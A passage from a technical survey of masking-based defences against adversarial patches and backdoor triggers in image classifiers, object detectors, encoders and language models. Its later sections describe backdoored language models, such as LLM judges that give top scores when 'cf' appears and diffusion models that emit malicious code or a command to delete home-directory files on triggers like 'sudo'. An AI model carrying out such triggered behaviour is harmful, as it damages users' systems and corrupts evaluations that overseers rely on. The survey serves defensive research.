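- PatchCleanser cannot fall back on a wrong majority. If the majority is wrong, the copy that hides the patch is a dissenter with the true label. All its second-round copies get the true label too, so it passes the test.

The method works with any image classifier. The table shows results for a vision transformer with 36 masks.

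| Dataset | Patch size | Accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with PatchCleanser | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 84.8% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 84.8% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| ImageNette | 2% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

Clean accuracy hardly falls because PatchCleanser does not reject a picture when the first-round predictions disagree. If the model mislabels one masked copy, the wrong label usually fails the second round, and PatchCleanser returns the majority label, which is correct. The best earlier recovery defence that Xiang and colleagues tested on ImageNet had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy for a patch covering 2% of the picture.

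Recovery is still harder to guarantee than detection, because the classifier has to classify pictures with two masks instead of one. When Xiang and colleagues gave Minority Reports the same masks as PatchCleanser, its certified accuracy for detection was 74.3%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser's recovery. But Minority Reports reached that figure by raising more false alarms. When both systems had a clean accuracy of about 84%, both had a certified accuracy of about 60%. Using fewer masks also weakens PatchCleanser's guarantee. In its fastest setting, certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3% on a sample of 5,000 pictures, while clean accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.7%.

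Later defences reuse double masking. To save computation, *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply it to a network's intermediate features, as PatchGuard++ does with single masks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give one picture several labels.

### Covering each patch several times in one round

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second round of masking with more masks in the first. The masks overlap enough that at least $k$ of them completely hide any patch, with $k=6$ in the main tests. For a 32-pixel patch, each mask is 48 pixels wide and hides less than 5% of the picture, while two of PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks can together hide 16%.

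A mask of width $w$ hides a patch of width $a$ as long as the patch's centre lies within an interval of length $w-a$. To hide each patch with $u$ masks in one direction and $v$ in the other, CertMask needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{u\,n}{w-a} \right\rceil \cdot \left\lceil \frac{v\,n}{w-a} \right\rceil$$

masks. With $n=224$, $w=48$, $a=32$, $u=3$ and $v=2$, this is 42 × 28 = 1,176.

Lyu and colleagues describe CertMask's computation as proportional to the number of masks, rather than to its square as in PatchCleanser. But CertMask uses many more masks, so at these settings it does not reduce the number of predictions. Its single round uses 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser's 36 masks produce only 666 different copies with one or two masks, and a clean picture usually needs only the 36 single-mask copies.

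CertMask's reported results are much better than PatchCleanser's. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, its certified accuracy is 75.5%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, and its clean accuracy is 84.5%, compared with 83.9%. It is less clear what the certified accuracy guarantees. If the labels disagree, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly $k$ times, or the most common label if no label does. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks hide a patch, and none proves that this counting rule returns the right label.

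The rule could fail on an attacked stop sign. Six copies hide the whole sticker and get the label "stop". If a seventh copy hides enough of the sticker to get "stop" as well, that label appears seven times instead of six. CertMask may then find no label that appears exactly six times and return the majority label, "speed limit".

The effect of changing $k$ also raises doubts. For a 3% patch, certified accuracy was highest at $k=1$, at 78.6%, and fell to 74.0% at $k=6$. But recovery should be hardest to guarantee at $k=1$, when only one copy is certain to have the right label. The figures may therefore be the share of pictures whose masked copies all keep the right label, which is the condition for certified detection. If so, the masks still guarantee that the labels disagree when a harmful patch is present, but not that CertMask chooses the right label.

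### Certifying an input that may already contain a patch

The guarantees so far apply to clean pictures. A deployed system receives a picture that may already contain a patch, and it has neither the clean original nor the true label. Its user would like a certificate for the received picture, showing that the defence would give the clean original the same label.

Adapting PatchCleanser's condition to this purpose is harder than it seems. The defender could require every copy with one or two masks to have the same label as the incoming picture, instead of the true label. But Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this condition never holds for a patched version of a certified picture if the patch has changed the classifier's label, because one of the masks hides the patch and restores the original label.

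Planning for more patches does not help if the defence still requires every masked copy to get the same label as the incoming picture. The defence would guarantee the labels of more patched versions of a clean picture, but when a picture is attacked, the copy whose mask hides the attack would still get a different label.

MRCert instead uses a different condition for each type of input. To choose a label, it goes through four steps:

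1. If every copy with two masks has the same label as the whole picture, it treats the picture as clean and returns that label.
2. Otherwise it looks for a single mask whose copy keeps its label when any two further masks are added. If it finds one, it treats the picture as containing one patch and returns that copy's label.
3. Otherwise it looks for two masks whose joint copy keeps its label under any two further masks, and returns that label. This step is for pictures with two patches.
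4. If every test fails, it returns the label of the whole picture.

To issue a certificate, MRCert adds one more mask to the test that produced the label. If step 1 produced the label, every copy with three masks must have the same label as the whole picture. If step 2 produced it, at least one copy with a single mask must keep its label when any three more masks are added, for four in total. MRCert issues no certificate for labels from steps 3 and 4.

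To see why four masks are enough, take an attacked picture that received a certificate after step 2. Let $A$ be the mask from the certificate and $L$ the label of the copy masked with $A$. The clean original differs from the attacked picture only inside one patch-sized area, so it is enough to show that MRCert returns $L$ for every picture that differs from the attacked one only inside such an area. For any such picture, let $B$ be a mask that hides the area where the two differ. The two pictures are identical once $A$ and $B are applied, and the certificate ensures that their label remains $L$ under any two further masks.

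Now suppose MRCert receives the other picture. Step 1 tests all pairs of masks, including $A$ and $B$, so it can return only $L$. Step 2 tests each candidate mask together with $A$ and $B$, which again gives $L$, so no candidate with another label can pass. In step 3, the two candidate masks together with $A$ and $B$ make four masks, and the label is still $L$. MRCert never reaches step 4, because $A$ and $B$ pass the test in step 3, so it returns $L$ for the clean original too.

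Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures and compared MRCert with PatchCURE, using the same underlying classifier for both. The last column includes only pictures whose patch fooled that classifier. The two columns for clean pictures use the whole ImageNet validation set.

| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on patched pictures | Correct and certified when the patch fooled the classifier |
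|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | 67.6% | 0% |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 62.4% | 35.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | 62.2% | 0% |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 49.0% | 24.8% |

PatchCURE recovered more correct labels from the patched pictures, but it could not certify any of the successful attacks. MRCert gives up some accuracy to identify labels a user can rely on. It loses more accuracy with larger patches because the masks grow with the patch, and four masks together can hide most of the object. On the ten classes of ImageNette, MRCert certified 88.1% of the successful attacks with 16-pixel patches and 80.2% with 32-pixel patches.

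The attack used to make the patches in this test targeted the underlying classifier and did not account for MRCert's recovery steps. The theory also provides a bound that covers every possible patch. If the classifier correctly labels every copy of a clean picture with up to four masks, MRCert will return and certify that label for any patched version. On ImageNet, 38.7% of clean pictures met this condition for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches.

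Another type of defence classifies narrow strips of a picture separately and takes a vote. It can also certify patched inputs, but each strip contains less information than a picture with a few masks. The version that Zhou and colleagues tested had a clean accuracy of only 71.4%, with corresponding bounds of 30.5% and 12.1%.

MRCert's certificate holds only if the input is clean or contains a single patch within the size limit. Even then, the certified label may be wrong, because if the defence would mislabel the clean original, MRCert can certify the same wrong label for a patched version.

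### Where the guarantees stop

A patch larger than the size limit can be too big for any mask to cover completely. In the mask set calculated earlier for 32-pixel patches, one mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the next covers pixels 33 to 96. A 40-pixel patch that starts at pixel 30 ends at pixel 69, so both masks leave part of it visible. The attack may still fail, but the proof no longer applies.

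A defender who is unsure of the patch's size can plan for a larger one. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls from 62.1% for 32-pixel patches to 46.1% for 64-pixel patches and 20.5% for 112-pixel patches, which fill a quarter of the picture. Clean accuracy stays above 80% at all three sizes. A defender who overestimates the patch therefore loses guarantees on some pictures but little clean accuracy.

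The shape of the patch matters as well as its area, since a long strip can stick out of a square mask with a larger area. Xiang and colleagues showed how to cover every rectangle that fills up to 1% of the picture, or about 502 pixels, using masks based on six shapes. For example, a rectangle between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so it fits inside a 12×83 shape. Covering all rectangles instead of only square patches reduced PatchCleanser's certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8% on a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures.

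The proof also fails if there are more patches than the defender assumed, because a single mask may hide one patch and leave another visible. PatchCleanser can handle two patches by using pairs of masks instead of single masks. Certification then requires the correct label under every combination of four masks. In the same sample, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the picture and 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each, although the attacker controlled the same number of pixels in both cases.

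The proofs also require the picture outside the patch to stay exactly the same. This condition holds when a researcher pastes a patch into a digital image. Two photographs of a real sign, taken with and without a sticker, will also differ in lighting and camera position, and the proofs do not cover those differences.

Finally, the guarantee does not cover clean pictures that the defender could not certify. With a 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchCleanser labels 83.9% of clean pictures correctly but certifies only 62.1%, so more than a fifth of the pictures get the right label with no guarantee that it would survive an attack. A missing certificate does not prove that a successful patch exists, because the proof assumes that the attacker can control every masked copy in which part of the patch is visible. But an attacker who can choose which sign to put a sticker on can pick an uncertified one.

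## Checking object detectors and image encoders

Comparing labels before and after masking works only if the model gives each picture a single label, so defenders of object detectors and image encoders need to compare something else. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence. An image encoder returns only an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the picture for other programs to use.

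### What a trigger does to a list of boxes

To compare two lists of boxes, a defender first has to match them, for instance by treating two boxes as the same object if they overlap by more than half. Masking a region can then make a box appear, disappear, move or change its label. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained detectors with backdoors that had four effects. The last column shows what a defender should see after covering the trigger.

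| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Effect of covering it |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | creates a false object around the trigger | a box disappears |
| Regional misclassification | changes the label of a nearby object | one label changes |
| Global misclassification | changes the labels of all objects in the picture | many labels change |
| Object disappearance | hides a nearby object | a box appears |

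A box that disappears after masking is weak evidence of an attack, because covering a real object also removes its box. A new box is much stronger evidence, because masking part of a clean image rarely makes the detector report a new object.

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the regional attack on a detector for MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 types of object. The detector gave the attacker's label to 99.5% of the objects with triggers, but it also still found 75.9% of them under their true label. Covering the trigger on an object found under both labels would remove the false box and leave the true one unchanged. An attack can also shift a box without changing its label. In *Phantom* (2026), the trigger is an overlap between two ordinary objects, such as a person and a car, so there is no planted patch to cover.

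Chan and colleagues also proposed a check called Detector Cleanse. It blends pieces of 100 clean objects into each detected box and measures the entropy of the predicted labels, which is high when the detector spreads its probability over many labels. A trigger that forces a label should keep the entropy unusually low, while one that suppresses an object should raise it. The check flags a picture if the average entropy for any box falls outside the normal range. In a test with 500 clean and 500 attacked pictures, it classified between 82.6% and 91.0% of the pictures correctly, depending on the attack. It cannot test an object that a trigger hides completely, because the detector produces no box for it.

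### Testing detections against new backgrounds

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRACE, which uses separate tests for false objects and hidden ones. The test for false objects relies on detectors using the surroundings to recognise things. A car is easier to recognise on a road than in the sky, so the detector's confidence in a real car changes with the background. A backdoored detector has learned to link a fixed pattern to a label, so its confidence in a false object hardly changes.

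TRACE blends the picture $x$ with about 30 background images $\delta$, one at a time, and records the confidence $c_i$ of each detection $i$. Its measure is the variance of the most stable detection:

$$V_{\text{background}}(x)=\min_i\;\mathrm{Var}_{\delta}\Big[c_i\big((1-\alpha)x+\alpha\delta\big)\Big]$$

The opacity $\alpha$ is low (0.15 in one of the paper's illustrations), so blending changes the context without erasing the objects. A low variance suggests a trigger.

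Some real objects are just as stable. Stop signs, for example, all have the same shape and colour, and detectors recognise them with high confidence almost anywhere. TRACE therefore compares each detection with a reference picture of its class, using a standard measure of structural similarity, and leaves the detection out of the minimum if the similarity exceeds 0.1. This works because stop signs look much alike, whereas most other real objects and triggers look quite different from a single reference picture.

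### Probing for hidden objects

The background test cannot find a trigger that hides objects, because the detector gives no confidence score for an object it misses. A saliency map could show that the detector is ignoring the area around the trigger, but TRACE is meant for defenders with only black-box access. Zhang and colleagues instead paste a small clean object into the picture at different positions and record the detector's confidence in it at each position.

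The choice of object matters. The detector's confidence in a car rose and fell as the car was moved across a clean picture, and it stopped detecting a surfboard after a slight shift. Its confidence in a stop sign stayed high everywhere, so a drop is more likely to come from something in the picture.

Zhang and colleagues then put an object-hiding trigger in the centre of the picture. The detector's confidence in the stop sign was high near the edges and dropped sharply close to the trigger, because the trigger suppresses detections around it. Confidence recovered when the stop sign completely covered the trigger. They call this the "Island Effect". Covering the trigger masks it, so the object it was hiding may also reappear.

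Suppose a defender moves a stop sign through seven positions and gets these confidences, which are made up for this example. In the attacked picture, the trigger is at position 4.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Attacked | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The second difference, $c_{p-1}-2c_p+c_{p+1}$, measures how sharply the confidence bends at position $p$. At position 4 it is 0.30 − 1.80 + 0.25 = −1.25 for the attacked picture and −0.02 for the clean one. The absolute values of the second differences at positions 2 to 6 add up to 5.11 for the attacked picture and 0.06 for the clean one.

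TRACE uses the two-dimensional equivalent, the Laplacian $\nabla^2$, and adds a term for new detections:

$$\int_\Omega\Big(\big|\nabla^2 c(p)\big|+\big\lVert\,[F(p+\Delta p)-F(p)]_+\big\rVert_1\Big)\,dp$$

Here $\Omega$ is the area of the picture, $F(p)$ is the detector's output with the stop sign at $p$, and $[\cdot]_+$ keeps only increases. To save queries, TRACE pastes several stop signs at random, non-overlapping positions in each copy and repeats this about 50 times. Its measure is $V_{\text{probe}}$, the variance across all the sampled positions.

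A low background variance and a high probe variance both suggest an attack, so TRACE combines them into one score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

$$T(x)=\sigma\big(V_{\text{probe}}(x)\big)-\sigma\big(V_{\text{background}}(x)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This formula gives the two tests unequal weight. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so the background term can change the score by at most about 0.06. If the probe variance differs by more than that between clean pictures, that difference could outweigh the evidence of a false object.

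### How well TRACE works

Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on MS-COCO, PASCAL VOC (photographs with 20 types of object) and synthetic pictures of traffic signs. They used three detectors with different designs: YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and DETR. According to the paper's *Supplementary Material* (2025), they made sure each attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the results give little evidence about weak triggers.

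The table shows the AUC for YOLOv5 on MS-COCO, where 0.5 would be no better than chance.

| Attack | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 0.913 | 0.650 |
| Regional misclassification | 0.932 | 0.590 |
| Global misclassification | 0.924 | 0.608 |
| Disappearance of one class | 0.880 | 0.692 |
| Disappearance of any object near the trigger | 0.868 | 0.669 |
| Disappearance of all objects in the picture | 0.968 | 0.730 |
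| Disappearance when two ordinary objects appear together | 0.817 | 0.662 |

The high AUC for object generation shows that the background test can work despite its small weight in the formula. TRACE's average AUC on MS-COCO was 0.90 with YOLOv5, 0.85 with Faster R-CNN and 0.82 with DETR. Four checks designed for classifiers, including STRIP and TeCo, did worse than TRACE in every case. Detector Cleanse did much worse here than in Chan and colleagues' own test. Zhang and colleagues had to write their own version because the original code was not public, so the comparison may be unfair to Detector Cleanse.

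TRACE was weakest against the attack in the last row, where the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects. The detector still has to recognise these objects in clean pictures, so the tests have no unusual pattern to find.

To use TRACE, a defender needs the detector's confidence for each box, background images from the internet, one reference picture per class and an object that the detector recognises reliably in any position. The defender does not need the model's internals, its training data or examples of attacks. A stop sign works as the object on MS-COCO, but it is not one of PASCAL VOC's 20 classes, so a detector trained only on those classes needs a different object.

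A defender with more access can also check the detector before using it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, count how often each class appears among the detector's predictions before it removes duplicate boxes. They find that a backdoor shifts these frequencies away from those in the training data, even on clean pictures. This check can reveal a tampered detector, but not which incoming pictures carry the trigger.

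### Following an embedding as the picture disappears

People often download an image encoder and build their own classifier or captioning system on top of it. If someone has put a backdoor in the encoder, a trigger moves the embedding to a location the attacker chose, and the error carries over to every system that uses the embedding. The defender may not know which labels or captions those systems will produce.

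*BackdoorIDS* checks only how a picture's embedding changes as more of the picture is masked. While a trigger is active, almost all of the encoder's attention is on it, so masking other parts of the picture hardly changes the embedding. Once the masks cover enough of the trigger to disable it, the encoder's attention returns to the ordinary content and the embedding changes abruptly. A clean picture's embedding changes more gradually because no single feature controls it.

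The system computes an embedding $e_i$ after hiding each square of its 16×16 grid, up to three quarters of the picture. It measures the distance between two embeddings by the angle between them:

$$d_{ij}=1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

The average distance between the first $k=5$ embeddings shows how much the embedding moves at the start. The system multiplies this average by a factor $s$ to get a radius:

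$$r=s\cdot\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{\substack{i,j\le k\\ i\neq j}}d_{ij}$$

The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups the whole sequence. It puts embeddings in the same cluster if a chain of neighbours connects them, where each step is no longer than $r$ and enough other embeddings are close by. The system accepts the picture if all the embeddings form one cluster and raises an alarm if they form more than one.

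Suppose an encoder has an $s$ of 50. In an attacked picture, the first five embeddings might be 0.001 apart on average, which gives a radius of 0.05. If the embedding jumps by 0.3 when the trigger stops working, no chain can cross the gap and the sequence splits in two. In a clean picture, the first embeddings might be 0.004 apart, which gives a radius of 0.2. If later steps are around 0.02, the whole sequence stays together.

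The defender needs the encoder's embeddings but no labels, clean pictures or training data. They also have to choose $s$, and the right value depends on the encoder. The tests used $s = 5$ for small encoders trained from scratch and $s = 50$ for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which were trained on much larger collections of pictures and text.

### How well BackdoorIDS works

The tests covered four attacks, one of them on two versions of CLIP. The triggers were white squares for BadEncoder and Drupe, an optimised patch for BadCLIP, and a faint pattern over the whole picture for BadVision. The table compares BackdoorIDS with PatchProc, which checks labels patch by patch, and with DeDe, which trains a second network to reconstruct pictures and looks for large errors. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

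| Attack | BackdoorIDS | PatchProc | DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8% / 17.4% | 84.3% / 22.7% | 89.0% / 18.5% |
| Drupe | 82.8% / 19.2% | 74.7% / 25.1% | 69.9% / 20.9% |
| BadCLIP, convolutional network | 93.1% / 28.4% | 63.1% / 31.8% | 70.2% / 25.3% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% / 25.8% | 83.0% / 26.8% | 55.1% / 28.0% |
| BadVision | 97.0% / 23.8% | 41.0% / 27.5% | 7.0% / 29.7% |

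BackdoorIDS detected the most attacks in every row. Its detection rate was lower for Drupe partly because some triggers did not work. Fewer than half of the attacked pictures that BackdoorIDS missed produced the attacker's label. About 8% of all pictures with Drupe's trigger passed the check and produced that label.

The BadVision result is surprising because masking normally fails against a pattern spread over the whole picture. BackdoorIDS needs only a sudden shift in the embedding, which can happen once the masks cover about half of the pattern, and does not need the rest of the picture to produce a correct label. But the test included only 100 attacked pictures and one trigger of this kind, so it does not show that the method catches faint patterns in general.

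False alarms are a more serious problem. The test against BadCLIP on the vision transformer used 2,500 attacked and 47,500 clean ImageNet pictures. BackdoorIDS flagged about 2,400 of the attacked pictures and about 12,200 of the clean ones, so about five out of six alarms were false. If every flagged picture counts as a failure, accuracy on clean pictures falls from 61.4% to 46.9%.

A coarser grid reduces this problem. With a grid of 8×8 squares instead of 16×16, the false positive rate for the same attack fell from 25.8% to 6.7%, but the true positive rate also fell, from 95.8% to 86.4%. About two in five alarms would then be correct instead of one in six. For BadEncoder, the false positive rate fell from 17.4% to 12.7% and the true positive rate from 95.8% to 91.3%. This is probably because the first few large squares hide more of the picture and move the embedding further, which widens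 the radius relative to later jumps.

The share of the picture that the system hides matters less, and both rates changed little between 50% and 90%. At 50%, the masks sometimes missed BadCLIP's patch, and the system caught slightly fewer attacks. When the masks covered the whole picture, false alarms rose sharply. The order of the squares made almost no difference. Over ten random orders, the true positive rate stayed between 94.7% and 96.5% for BadEncoder and for BadCLIP on the vision transformer.

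## Masking words in prompts to find backdoor triggers

A defender who masks a picture has to choose the size and shape of the region to hide. Text is easier to divide, because a language model already processes it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The defender can mask one token at a time and see how the model's output changes. This suits the simplest backdoor triggers, which are single rare words such as "cf".

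The defender must also choose what to put in the token's place. Deleting the token works with any model, but it shifts the words that follow and can break the grammar. A special mask symbol suits some models, including BERT and RoBERTa, because they learned to fill gaps marked with it during training. A neutral word can change the output by itself, just as a grey square can change a picture's label. To reduce this effect, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tries many words of little meaning in prompts for image generators, discards those that noticeably affect clean prompts and takes the median result over the rest. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) changes only one or two characters of a suspicious word, which may be enough to stop it matching the trigger.

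### Removing words that do not fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed an early check for text that looks for words that don't belong in their sentence. It relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a sentence $s$ with words $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(s)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

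ONION deletes each word in turn and calculates how far the perplexity falls:

$$f_i=\mathrm{PPL}(s)-\mathrm{PPL}(s\text{ without }w_i)$$

Suppose the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie" has a perplexity of 400, which drops to 90 without "cf" and to 380 without "3D". Each word's score is the drop in perplexity when it is removed, so "cf" scores 310 and "3D" scores 20. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the model it protects.

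ONION computes the perplexities with GPT-2 and doesn't use the protected model, so it measures how odd a word is rather than how much the word influences the protected model's output. An unusual surname can score highly even if it doesn't affect the output, and a trigger scores low if it is a common word that fits the sentence.

Looking for odd words worked well enough against the attacks of the time, most of which inserted rare words or unrelated sentences. Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks on classifiers of sentiment, offensive language and news topics. It lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point.

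In tests on a BERT classifier of film reviews with rare-word triggers, ONION removed the trigger from 75.7% of the attacked reviews. The attack always succeeded when the trigger remained, but only 18.1% of the time when ONION removed it. ONION also deleted an average of 0.57 ordinary words from each attacked review, most of them rare. In one review it removed both the trigger "mn" and the harmless word "screen". Such mistakes did little damage, since the rest of a review usually still shows whether the writer liked the film.

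Whole-sentence triggers were harder to remove because their words fit together, so deleting a single word does not make the text much more fluent. On the same reviews, an attack that inserted a fixed sentence still succeeded 75.6% of the time after ONION had run.

### False alarms when ONION flags inputs

Deleting a harmless word from a clean input may not matter, but flagging the input because of that deletion causes a false alarm. In the test on film reviews, ONION removed at least one word from 28.8% of the clean reviews, so a defender who treated every removal as evidence of an attack would have flagged all of them.

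In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ONION as an alarm in this way. They studied language models that act as judges, scoring other models' answers from 1 to 5. In the most severe version of their attack, they put "cf" into 10% of a judge's training examples and gave those examples the top score. The judge then gave the top score to 93.8% of answers containing "cf", and the average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9.

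ONION flagged 93.75% of the answers with rare-word triggers, but also 82.5% of the clean ones. Most long answers probably contain at least one odd word even without an attack. Tong and colleagues also trained judges to respond to a biblical writing style and to an unusual sentence structure. ONION flagged 81.25% of the answers in the biblical style and the same share of clean answers. For the sentence structure, it flagged 78.75% of the attacked answers and 81.25% of the clean ones, so it was no better than chance at recognising either trigger.

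Removing words instead of flagging the input doesn't help against such triggers either. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), which studies emotional styles as triggers, reports how often several attacks on large language models still worked after ONION had cleaned the input. On news articles, the CBA attack succeeded between 26% and 50% of the time, depending on the model, but Sleeper and Paraesthesia succeeded at least 98% of the time.

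### Measuring sensitivity with random masks

To measure influence, a defender has to run the protected model on masked copies. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) does this with masking-differential prompting (MDP). MDP protects a model that classifies a sentence by filling a gap, for example by completing "the movie is" with "great" or "terrible". The defender needs only a few labelled examples, 16 per class in the main tests.

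MDP masks random tokens and records how the model's probabilities for the gap change. Masking the trigger changes them a lot, while masking an ordinary word usually has little effect, so the changes vary more from mask to mask for an attacked input. To measure the variation, MDP ranks the labelled examples by how closely their probabilities match those of the input, and checks how much each mask changes the ranking.

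Xi and colleagues tested MDP on RoBERTa-large with five datasets and five attacks. It missed at most 10.9% of the attacked inputs and flagged at most 5.4% of the clean ones. They state that MDP missed the fewest attacks in every case, but in their results ONION missed fewer in 3 of the 25 combinations of dataset and attack. The ranking of examples was essential. When they measured only changes in the model's confidence in its label, the share of rare-word attacks that MDP missed rose from 1.8% to 24.9% on one set of film reviews and from 5.1% to 83.1% on product reviews.

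### UNMASK's influence and independence scores

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNMASK, which combines influence with a better measure of oddness. Masked diffusion language models start with an answer made entirely of mask symbols and replace them with words over a series of steps. At each step they predict all the masked positions at once, using the visible text on both sides of each one.

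To find the influence of token $i$, UNMASK masks it in the prompt and compares the model's first predictions with those for the full prompt. Let $p_j(v)$ be the probability of word $v$ at position $j$ of the answer, and $p_j^{(-i)}(v)$ the same probability with token $i$ masked. The change at that position is

$$d_{ij}=\sum_v p_j(v)\log\frac{p_j(v)}{p_j^{(-i)}(v)} .$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that Sridhar and colleagues used for missingness bias. UNMASK averages it over the five positions that change most:

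$$\mathrm{Infl}(i)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }5}d_{ij}$$

An average over the whole answer, which has 128 positions in the tests, could hide a trigger that controls only a few words.

As with pictures, influence alone cannot tell a trigger from ordinary content. Changing "Python" to a mask symbol in a request for code may change every line. UNMASK therefore also calculates how poorly a token fits its context. Let $c$ be the probability of the token when the model sees the rest of the prompt, and $m$ its probability when every token in the prompt is masked. The independence score is

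$$\mathrm{Ind}(i)=\frac{m}{m+c} .$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If the token belongs in the prompt, its probability is $c$. If someone inserted it without regard to the context, its probability is $m$. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the token was inserted is $m/(m+c)$. A score above one half means the context makes the token less likely.

This corrects ONION's tendency to penalise rare words. For example, "quokka" might have a probability of $m=0.00001$ without context but $c=0.01$ in a question about Australian marsupials, which would give it an independence score of only about 0.001.

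The suspicion score of a token is the product of the two:

$$\text{suspicion}(i)=\mathrm{Ind}(i)\times\mathrm{Infl}(i)$$

UNMASK flags the prompt if any token's suspicion score exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts, and reports the highest-scoring token as the likely trigger. The check takes a single prediction step and finishes before the model starts to write.

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that sorts a list of names, one of which is "quokka", and the trigger "sudo" appears at the start of the prompt. The scores below are invented.

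| Token | Influence | $m$ | $c$ | Independence | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sudo", the trigger | 4.5 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.80 | 3.60 |
| "Python", an influential ordinary word | 5.0 | 0.003 | 0.297 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| "quokka", a rare harmless word | 0.02 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

Only "sudo" scores highly on both influence and poor fit with its context. "Python" has the most influence and "quokka" fits its context worst, so using either score alone would flag a harmless word.

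### Why UNMASK uses only the first step

As the model reveals more of its answer, the visible words begin to determine the rest. Once half of a malicious command has appeared, the model can complete it without the trigger, so masking the trigger has little effect.

Wang and colleagues express this idea as an equation. Let $P$ be the distribution of answers to the full prompt and $Q$ the distribution after masking one token. If $Y$ is the complete answer and $Z_t$ the part visible at a given step, the influence that remains is, on average,

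$$\Delta_t=D(P_Y\,\|\,Q_Y)-D(P_{Z_t}\,\|\,Q_{Z_t}) ,$$

where $D$ is the same divergence as before. The first term is fixed. The second is zero when the answer is fully hidden and can only grow as more of it appears, so the remaining influence is greatest at the start.

The equation describes whole answers in an idealised process, while UNMASK measures influence at each position separately. A token would therefore get an influence score of zero if it determined whether two words in the answer matched but left both possibilities for each word equally likely. In practice, the first step worked well. On three backdoored models, the trigger's influence peaked within the first eight steps for 86% to 99% of prompts, and by step 16 it had fallen to between 2% and 7% of its initial value.

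### How well UNMASK works

Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 models, each backdoored with one of two attacks. Eight of the models came from the developers of an attack called BadDLM, which used "sudo" at the start of the prompt to trigger one of four effects: writing malicious code, obeying harmful requests, changing an attribute of the answer or inserting the attacker's content.

The other 32 used ShadowMask, an attack from *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The attack trains the model to start from a mixture of mask symbols and triggers, instead of mask symbols alone, and to turn that mixture into the attacker's text. Wang and colleagues used the same eight pairs of trigger and output for four models: LLaDA-8B, MMaDA-8B, Dream-7B and LLaDA2.0-mini. In one pair, the word "flummoxed" made the model output an instruction to delete every file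 in the home directory.

The researchers tested each backdoor on 100 prompts, with and without the trigger, so the clean and attacked prompts differed only in the trigger. At a false positive rate of 5%, UNMASK detected 99.3% of the attacked prompts on average, while the best of seven adapted defences detected 54.8%. That defence measured how improbable the prompt's tokens were on average, according to the model under test. UNMASK also identified the right token in over 99% of attacked prompts.

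ONION often identified the right word too, in 33% to 91% of attacked prompts depending on the attack and model. But it detected only 12% to 59% of attacks, because the oddest word in a clean prompt could score as highly as a trigger. Its results on the BadDLM prompts were identical for LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B because ONION doesn't use the protected model.

The adapted version of MDP detected between 2% and 49% of BadDLM attacks. This is weak evidence against the original method, because the adaptation masked 30% of the tokens at a time, measured the average change in the predictions, and did not rank labelled examples.

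Wang and colleagues also ran the check with influence alone and with independence alone to see how much each score contributes. The table gives the detection rates for LLaDA-8B at a false positive rate of 5%.

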